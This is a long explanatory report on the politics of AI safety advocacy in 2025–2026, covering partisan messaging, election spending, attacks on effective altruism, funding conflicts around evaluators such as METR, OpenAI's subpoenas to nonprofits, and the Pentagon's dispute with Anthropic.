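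Politicians also frame AI safety in terms that suit their party. In late 2026 the news site Transformer ran an article for each party in the same series. "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely" covered Representative Nathaniel Moran's message, and *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* was by Trahan (2026). The Republican headline emphasises the race and the Democratic one emphasises rules, but both are compatible with a law on AI safety.

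### Whether adapting is worth the cost

The case for adapting depends heavily on timing. Let *p* be the probability that the most important decisions about AI will come while the present party is in power. Suppose that adapting raises a proposal's chance of success by *a* under this party and lowers it by *b* under the next one. Adapting is then worthwhile if *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which means:

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

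If adapting the message gains 10 percentage points now and loses 5 later, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 33%. If it gains 2 points and loses 10, *p* has to be above 83%.

Leicht argues, in effect, that recasting a message to suit a new administration does little good and a lot of harm. Many people are already seeking the administration's favour, and its officials notice when a group that spent years asking for regulation suddenly calls its projects "America First". He thought AI safety groups were particularly bad at adapting their message because few of their staff had worked in party politics. They also had few respected conservatives to speak for them, and the largest donor's limits on right-of-centre work probably made that shortage worse. A clumsy attempt could leave a group worse off than saying nothing, because officials who had seen it as a source of expert advice would now see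 it as a political operator.

Sounding Republican could later hurt a group with Democrats, who were looking for a technology policy to set against Trump's and might reject sensible proposals that sounded Republican. Leicht thought the most likely outcome was also the worst one, in which a group fails to influence Republicans but sounds conservative enough for Democrats to reject it too. He added that some groups had the reverse problem, because they had pretended to be closer to Democrats under Biden and Republicans now doubted them even when they were sincere.

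Adapting to the party in power can also change what a group studies. A policy group can reasonably drop ideas that no Congress would pass, but if it also drops ideas that only the current Congress would reject, it will have little to offer the next one.

Leicht conceded that anyone who expected AI to start rapidly improving itself within a few years might dismiss most of his argument. He thought rapid self-improvement that soon was too unlikely to justify betting on one party. But by mid-2026 he was writing that "Takeoff is happening now", which makes a high value of *p* easier to defend. He wanted more groups in every political camp, and did not conclude that groups should side with Republicans.

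His two essays of 2025 are also in some tension. In February he wrote that politicians no longer saw safety experts as neutral, but in the later essay he advised groups with no natural fit with Republicans to protect their "plausible reputation of independent expertise". If that reputation had mostly gone, they had less to lose by adapting their message. His advice works best for groups that had stayed out of fights such as the one over SB 1047.

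Leicht thought groups should stress common ground with Republicans where it existed, for example on national security or the effects of AI on American workers. Where it did not exist, he thought a group would have to change its actual proposals. If a safety advocate returned to Congress with the same requests under the heading of "AI security", he argued, someone would ask what the difference was, and the answer couldn't be that Republicans prefer the word. Others would keep the original message even if it is unpopular. One commenter on *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*, a reply to Leicht, wrote that what they cared about was still how to prevent AI from killing everyone.

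### What the China argument can cost

National security is the most natural common ground between AI safety groups and Republicans, and some of their interests do overlap. A government that worries about attacks on its power grid has good reason to test what AI models can do. But an argument about beating China can also help people who want the opposite of what safety groups want.

Leicht gives the example of the Trump administration's 2025 decision to scrap Biden's limits on AI chip exports, which cleared the way for large sales to the Middle East. The administration justified the decision by the need to win the AI race, a phrase that AI policy groups had been repeating for months. Most of those groups opposed the decision, but they had made it harder for themselves to object by using the same phrase. Leicht warns against exaggerating their influence, and the administration would surely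 have found the phrase without them.

Replacing the word "safety" with "security" can also change which risks are discussed. A reader of Leicht's February post wrote that safety is about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm others might do to us. A government that takes security very seriously could conclude that it should build powerful AI faster. Leicht argued in March 2025 that AI's shift into national security was not inevitable and that people should stop treating it as if it were.

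Many of the American scientists who campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s had moral objections to nuclear weapons, but found that they had to support nuclear deterrence to have any influence. Equally qualified scientists then argued against the ban, which made the public less likely to see scientists as objective. The United States ratified a limited ban in 1963, so the campaigners' compromise may have achieved something.

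### Joint letters and separate groups

An organisation that sends one letter to both parties gives them the same message. The organisations that signed ARI's letter in September included the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the progressive Public Citizen, and safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House in the same month to publish its framework for AI security.

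Allies also put pressure on safety groups. Leicht traces the current coalition to 2025, when safety groups joined child safety campaigners, trade unions and right-wing populists to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws. Such a broad alliance is good at blocking proposals but bad at making deals, because most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced AI. A safety group willing to take that deal risks losing its allies if it says so. Leicht also worried that politicians would learn from the campaign against Trahan that they will be attacked for new ideas about AI safety.

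He therefore wanted many separate groups, each able to speak to one political camp. A free-market Republican might listen to a group that wants strict rules for the most powerful models and almost none for the rest, while a left-wing populist would prefer one with no ties to AI companies. Any major law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so someone has to be able to explain the law to each camp. Opponents would also find it harder to attack many different groups than a few similar ones.

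Defenders of the current strategy reply that one well-funded coalition can achieve more than a dozen small groups that contradict one another can. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and think no Democrat can win without labour and child safety groups. Leicht took this argument seriously, but he doubted anyone knew enough about the right policy to commit entirely to one version of it.

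Separate groups also make insincerity harder to spot. If one donor pays a conservative group to promise victory over China and a progressive group to promise a treaty with it, neither group has contradicted itself. The donor's sincerity would then have to be judged by whether the donor could defend both messages in public.

### Staying silent on other causes

Another way to avoid looking partisan is to talk only about AI. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, published on the LessWrong forum before the midterms, describes a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She warns Congress about it, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform, which would make people wonder how worried she really was.

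The contributor accepts that AI safety is political, since it involves asking governments to regulate rich companies and sign treaties, but advises the field to avoid all other politics, such as immigration, feminism or the Middle East. Organisations should take no position on these subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety. Individuals should be more careful the more public their role is. The field should also look for supporters in both parties.

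The main evidence is that climate change became partisan even though almost everyone wants a habitable planet. The contributor gives three reasons: fossil fuel companies spent heavily to make the issue look left-wing, the proposed solutions resembled things the left already wanted, and activists took up unrelated left-wing causes. Only the third was fully under the activists' control, so staying silent on those causes might have helped them much less than the comparison suggests. AI safety faces problems similar to the first two. A commenter added that not all right-wing voters reject climate policy, and that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly split on it.

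Another commenter thought the field had been wrong to keep its distance from the left, because people with left-wing suspicions of big business would have been less willing to join AI companies and help them race. The contributor replied that much of the left saw AI as a scam rather than a danger, and named Republicans who were worried about AI, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. Other people in AI safety see their various causes as one problem, that humans are bad at cooperating, and would find it artificial to discuss only AI.

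Following this advice would mean a lot of self-censorship, though for a reason people could accept openly. It is also much easier to follow on immigration than on data centres, where AI and other politics overlap. In February 2025 Leicht warned safety groups against joining environmentalists who opposed data centres, because people would blame the safety movement for whatever its allies did. Opposing data centres has since become very popular with voters, but it splits politicians. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A safety group that campaigned against data centres would gain support from many voters in both parties, but in Congress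 it would look like a Democratic group.

### Spending on candidates

Some people who worry about AI safety tried to influence elections directly. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 elections.

Many donors were responding to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and started in August 2025 with about $100 million from technology investors and executives. It works through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who is active in EA in New York, told Curi he began donating because he feared such a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" network would scare politicians into silence. He gave to candidates of both parties. Other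 donors also said they mainly wanted to stop industry money from silencing candidates, not to help a party.

The largest safety-minded network, Public First, has major backing from Anthropic. Like Leading the Future, it runs a separate arm for each party, with names suited to their audiences: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The advertisements are harder to judge because most of those from the competing AI networks do not mention AI. According to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, they deal with healthcare, the cost of living and corruption. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) describes the same pattern in a separate library of more than 175 advertisements. This choice of topics often left voters with no way of knowing what the money was for.

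Guardrails made its demands more openly. In October, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026), its political arm warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Safety advocates were now applying the kind of pressure that had worried Eliosoff. Some Democrats objected that Guardrails also opposed members of their own party, which could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

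The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Leicht thought the fight had achieved little and that such battles were scaring politicians away from talking about AI.

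### What the midterms showed

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, tallied how the candidates fared in November:

| Network | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed candidates in both parties, mostly in safe seats | Lost the three competitive races that Gage counts, all with Republicans |
| Public First | Backed candidates in both parties who favour safety rules | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
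| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed five candidates, one of them a Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together, a group led by Democratic campaigners | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

A candidate's party predicts nearly all of these results, so they are not good evidence that voters rewarded AI safety. In one Florida district, for example, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Moskowitz won. The swing to the Democrats does not obviously explain why Jimmy Gomez, the Democrat whom Guardrails opposed in California, lost his seat, but a single race is weak evidence.

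Newsweek's figures have the same problem. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, 13 had been enthusiastic about AI. To know whether their enthusiasm hurt them, one would also need to know what share of the House Republicans who kept their seats were enthusiastic.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which would have liked to claim a victory, yet they called AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. Local votes are better evidence on data centres. Opponents won 40 of 41 ballot measures, though these were not about dangerous AI systems.

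Leicht was right in 2025 that Republicans might soon lose Congress, but wrong to see little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority by 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Democrats have repeatedly called AI a top priority and that some mentioned it in their election victory speeches. Leicht's most important claim, that groups which had courted Republicans would lose credibility with Democrats, is still untested because the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. ARI could also have trouble with Democrats, who will then control the House, because it ran advertisements against one of them, Trahan.

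Any AI safety law would still need Republican support. Hashim expected Democrats to hold perhaps 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they would need to pass a bill, and Trump would also have to sign it.

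## How public attacks and legal demands affect safety groups

Opponents can weaken a safety group without answering its arguments, by persuading officials that it secretly works for a company or a party. The attack usually starts with a fact about who paid whom. Partisan outlets allege a motive, and then politicians repeat the accusation with the authority of their office. The group has to spend time answering, distance itself from anyone who embarrasses it, or go quiet. In 2025, some of OpenAI's critics faced a more direct threat when the company's lawyers demanded their private documents.

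### How a story about fellowships reached the Senate

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for Democratic senators through Horizon, a programme that *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy. That December Politico reported that RAND, a large research organisation partly funded by Open Philanthropy, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

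The New American, a right-wing magazine, cited the fellowships as evidence that "deep-pocketed companies" were stirring up fear to get policies that would benefit them financially, although the money came from a foundation. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz made much the same claim in letters to federal agencies. He wrote that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside", and he named Moskovitz.

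The fullest version of the case is in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Jason Matheny, who now runs RAND, was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became one of the main designers of limits on selling advanced chips to China. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the limits.

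The hiring details come from government documents, and Buchanan did not dispute them. But they don't show that he was working for Anthropic or its investors. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Anthropic's letter came after Biden left office. Many people with no stake in the company also wanted to keep the best chips out of China. Buchanan said that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

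The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. This selection leaves Cruz with a reasonable complaint, because if one donor pays for much of a field's training, officials who need an AI expert will mostly meet people that donor favoured.

Tani reports that Politico's stories bothered Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it hired more people with experience in political communications and renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The name change probably had other causes too, since the organisation was advising many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna by then.

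### The campaign against effective altruism in September 2026

The next wave moved much faster. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, in a thread that accused the companies of gambling with human lives. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views within three weeks. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

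By the middle of the month the administration was attacking effective altruism by name. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had been in a dispute with Anthropic, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax.

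In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) explains why effective altruism (EA) made a convenient target for the Trump administration. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. Some members have argued for open borders. The administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. Ridiculing a young, left-leaning movement is easier than arguing that the head of Anthropic is wrong about the company's products.

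The survey figures are fair evidence that EA's members are politically lopsided. But they describe EA's members, many of whom work on global poverty or animal welfare, rather than the staff of AI safety organisations. They are also little help in judging whether a particular safety proposal is left-wing. Conservative groups such as the Institute for Family Studies were asking the Senate for binding AI safety standards that same month.

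Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X to find out who was spreading the attacks. He sorted them into nine lines of argument, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or criticising the testing group METR, and found that each one spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to Leading the Future, the network that spent against Alex Bores. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left.

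Johnston runs a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, so he was not neutral. His method also makes the campaign look more organised than it may have been. He searched for accounts that were pushing these arguments, so he could not measure what share of all criticism came from people with industry links. Thousands of people reacting separately to the most widely read AI story of the year would also produce a sudden spike. The involvement of officials and lobbyists is well documented, but central coordination is only a possibility.

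### Which accusations hold up

The most popular accusation came from the blogger Kevin Bass, who called for a congressional investigation into Anthropic. According to 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), nearly six million people had seen his claims on X by 19 September, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of AI doom, had reposted them.

According to Bass (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to check AI models, and suggests METR. Bass argued that METR can't risk publishing anything that would ruin Anthropic, because it depends on a group of funders dominated by Good Ventures, which owns Anthropic shares. Bass valued those shares at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. Bass also argued that the same funders create the demand for the evaluators they support by paying for journalism about AI's dangers.

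The first steps of this argument are correct. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 he moved a stake reportedly worth $500 million to his charity. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of private money for AI safety that year. The $7.7 billion figure is Bass's own. If it is right, and Good Ventures' other assets have stayed near the $7.94 billion it held in 2024, about half of the foundation's wealth now depends on Anthropic.

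Bass's conclusion that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" doesn't follow, because even on his account the money comes from a donor that owns Anthropic shares, not Anthropic itself. The argument also depends on the funder's share of METR's budget, which can't be worked out from its share of funding for the whole field. The thread cites no test result that METR softened or held back.

Criticism of Anthropic on the main effective altruism (EA) forum is also evidence against the claim that the funders and their grantees work together to promote the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion there, includes accusations that Anthropic hid gag clauses in severance agreements and lobbied to weaken safety laws in California, New York and the European Union.

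Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a different accusation, that people who used to police speech on social media have moved into AI safety. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI in 2023 on a grant programme for involving the public in setting rules for AI. In 2021 he had suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's account, such as delaying posts for seven days or making readers answer questions before seeing some of them.

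Ovadya did make those suggestions, and someone who dislikes them has good reason to ask what he thinks chatbots should be allowed to say. But he offered them as alternatives to restoring or banning the account, which Facebook had already suspended. The link to METR is much weaker. The foundation objects that METR works with RAND, which gets over half its money from the federal government, but in 2026 that funding came from the Trump administration. It also objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, but an opinion about immigration has no obvious effect on a test of whether an AI system can escape human control.

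Some of the attacks rely on totals that combine different kinds of spending. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises a New York Post article as deceptive. The article used figures from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. According to the Post, a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, and "doomers" had given $611 million to candidates, political groups and safety organisations. It said 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. Coefficient Giving funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety, so its total spending is a poor measure of spending on warnings about AI. The 99.8% applies only to candidates, but a hurried reader could easily think that nearly all of the $611 million went to Democrats.

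### Journalists with safety donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Its supporters include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (September 2026) presented such funding as a reason to doubt warnings about AI risks.

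In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. NBC failed to disclose the connection between the fellowship and the institute until OpenAI complained.

The story should have disclosed this from the start, but the omission did not make it wrong. An OpenAI executive had himself published the text of one of the subpoenas. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani found that some fellows had written favourably about AI or critically about Anthropic, but still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters whose funders have a view on the subject. Even if donors have no say over coverage, they still have some influence, because paying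 for ten more AI reporters means more stories about AI.

### What would answer the conflict-of-interest criticism

Moskovitz gave his Anthropic shares to charity, so he no longer profits personally if the company does well. But the donation deepened another conflict of interest. Good Ventures, the largest funder of AI safety, now has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises, and less if a damaging safety report makes it fall. Its grantees can notice this even if Good Ventures never threatens anyone.

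The personal ties are close as well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. People often move between the AI companies, the groups that assess them and the funders of those groups, partly because few people have the skills. But an evaluator who may later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

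Good Ventures could publish the value of its Anthropic shares every year and explain who decides on grants to groups that assess the company. A testing group could publish:

- what share of its budget comes from each funder, and whether that funder owns part of a company the group tests
- which of its staff and board members own shares in such a company, used to work there or have close relatives there
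- whether the company can edit, delay or block its reports

Readers could then check Bass's argument about METR, but disclosure would not remove the incentive. If governments make outside testing compulsory, they could charge every large AI company a fee and have a regulator choose and pay the testers. That would also solve the older problem of companies picking their own testers.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

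In 2025 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Each side in a lawsuit can use subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to get documents from outsiders. OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had said publicly by October that they had received one.

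| Recipient | What OpenAI asked for, besides links to Musk |
|---|---|
| Encode, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin personally | All funders; everything on OpenAI's governance; everything on SB 53, a California AI safety bill |
| The Midas Project, and its founder Tyler Johnston personally | All funders; everything on OpenAI's governance and possible investors |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Everything on SB 1047 and on a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |
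| San Francisco Foundation | Everything on OpenAI's structure and governance |
| Ekō, a campaign group | Everything on OpenAI's governance |
| Future of Life Institute, and its president Max Tegmark personally | Requests that the institute called "quite broad" |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Who funded it |

In August, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with legal papers as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. The California legislature was still debating SB 53, a bill that Encode had worked on and OpenAI wanted to change. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed certain federal or international agreements.

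OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it. He called subpoenas routine, said lawyers normally start with broad requests and negotiate them down, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that a lawyer for the company said the aim was to learn whether the groups' funders owned stakes in OpenAI's rivals.

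OpenAI had some reason to suspect Musk's involvement. It accuses him of years of harassment and cites evidence that he coordinated with Mark Zuckerberg against it. Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Some of OpenAI's other evidence was weak. It suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, but the owners explained that the name came from the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

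A concern about Musk explains only some of the demands. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces all nine requests to Encode. Most are about Musk, Meta or a possible bid for OpenAI, but one covers all documents about SB 53, with contacts with Musk as only one example. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had campaigned alongside several of the recipients, pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding. He added that Ekō, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in Musk's case. All of the groups, however, had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

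Calvin and Johnston believe OpenAI wanted to intimidate them. The requests' breadth and timing fit that view, but no internal instruction has become public. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired very aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. Kwon's reply weakens this excuse, because he defended the requests after they became public.

The subpoenas produced little for OpenAI. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin says that OpenAI never replied. Kwon later wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported in August that a magistrate judge had blocked the company, at least for the time being, from inquiring further into Musk's offer to buy it and any part Meta had played in the offer. SB 53 became law in September,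 and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. The following May, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Semafor.

Responding was still costly for small groups. Encode had three full-time employees and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, and Johnston was its only employee. He says every insurer he approached afterwards refused to cover the group against legal costs, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. OpenAI had not asked any insurer to refuse, but being unable to get cover could affect a group that publishes criticism of rich companies long after the lawsuit ends.

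The demands also threatened the groups' sources. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, quotes Johnston telling the media outlet A More Perfect Union that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee the Midas Project had spoken to and what the group had said to them. A current employee thinking of contacting a watchdog might well have decided against it after reading that, even though Johnston had not handed over everything OpenAI wanted.

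Safety groups that want AI companies to be more open should be willing to name their large donors. Naming donors is a much smaller demand than handing over private messages with legislators and whistleblowers, particularly to the company they criticise.

### Which groups went quiet and which spoke up

The best-known targets became more outspoken. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to publish the full story, because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill. His thread spread widely. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded that the subpoenas did not "seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Johnston later investigated the next round of attacks.

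These cases are a biased sample, because people who decide to keep quiet usually don't discuss it publicly. Johnston wrote that the subpoena might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced. Nobody knows how many small groups dropped a report on OpenAI, or never started one, after reading about his insurance.

Safety groups were also trying harder to reach the public before the September attacks. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described them backing online videos and finding allies as politically different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Growing public anger at AI companies gave the groups a larger audience, which explains the outreach better than defiance does.

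It is harder to tell how many organisations have dropped the EA label because of political attacks. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, although Anthropic had many links to the movement. But people had been avoiding the label since Sam Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy in 2022, and some safety organisations never used it. Dropping it also gives little protection, because a group's funding and its employees' careers stay on record. Critics attacked METR through its donors and its chief executive's opinions, and the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from the US testing centre because he had worked at Anthropic.

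### Why a poll can't show that the attacks backfired

In September 2026 a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini presents this as a problem for the administration, because hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign against EA began. The poll shows that the fear was still common despite the attacks, but not that the attacks increased it.

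Too much else happened in the same few weeks. Coxon's thread reached a huge audience, and the heads of the leading companies echoed parts of it. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. Fortune (2026) also argued that a similar warning by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 had no public backlash against AI to build on, whereas by 2026 many people were already angry about data centres.

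A national average could also rise even if the attacks worked. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans saw a moderate risk in August, and that Coxon's resignation raised both figures to 67%. Suppose the attacks, which were aimed at Republicans, then lowered the Republican figure to 59%. If the parties are the same size, the average would be 63%, still eight points higher than in August.

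The poll also should have asked whether people trust outside evaluators, rather than whether they think AI is dangerous. Someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still think that METR is a front for Anthropic, and officials who want to prevent regulation may care more about the second belief. A better test would show the Pentagon's post about EA to a random half of a large sample, then ask everyone whether they trust outside evaluators and would support a law requiring them. It would also need to separate the results by party, since a safety law needs Republican votes.

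## What happened when the government put pressure on Anthropic

Several of the officials who attacked EA in September 2026 had already spent months in conflict with Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they wanted to put safety first. It also sells its Claude models to businesses and the military, which makes it vulnerable to government pressure. In 2026 the government cancelled contracts, frightened Anthropic's customers and restricted what the company sells.

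If Anthropic had given in, it would probably have dropped policies the government disliked, talked less about danger or stopped publishing awkward research. Its public statements make the first two fairly easy to check.

### The accusation of fear-mongering

In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that would suit it and burden smaller rivals. He had also accused it of making "woke AI". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a well-known technology investor, defended the company.

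Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He called Vice President Vance's recent comments on AI wise. To show what the company had in common with the administration, he cited its military agreement worth up to $200 million, its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and the former Trump officials on an advisory council. But he defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, the California safety law, and its opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and he still opposed selling advanced chips to China.

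404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the statement as a set of promises to the administration. The statement's tone was deferential, but its policies were not new. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* had praised much of Trump's plan while asking for strict export controls and transparency rules, and Amodei still wanted both in October. The clearest effect was on what he emphasised. He promised to be honest about AI's risks but did not mention the ones Anthropic is best known for warning about, such as AI escaping human control.

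The friendlier approach continued into December. Anthropic's head of national security testified to the Senate about China (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Two days later Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the meetings as an attempt to repair relations. The next month Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against governments' abuse of AI, including in democracies, so if he was trying to please the White House, he did not do so for long.

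### The dispute over military use

Anthropic made its biggest concession to the Pentagon before anyone had punished it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses", without the restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy. The company agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It had already loosened some of its civilian rules for the government version of Claude.

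On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand was not initially aimed at Anthropic. The government began punishing Anthropic only in late February. The sequence of events below comes from Anthropic's statements and from Judge Rita Lin's order of 26 March, which a forum user posted in full as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

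| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26 February | Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its exceptions. He threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act | Refused, but offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier |
| 27 February | Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it | Promised to sue |
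| 4–5 March | Two letters from Hegseth, citing different laws, made the company a supply chain risk | Repeated that it would sue, and offered its models at nominal cost during the handover |

Anthropic's refusal was firm but covered only two uses of its AI, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and supported lawful spying on foreigners. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI was too unreliable, but wrote that they might eventually "prove critical for our national defense". He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on making the technology more reliable.

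He worded the refusal in patriotic terms. He used the administration's preferred name for the Pentagon, the Department of War, and wrote of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States". AI safety researchers normally use "existential" for risks to humanity's survival. Anthropic was blunter the next day, writing in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two exceptions.

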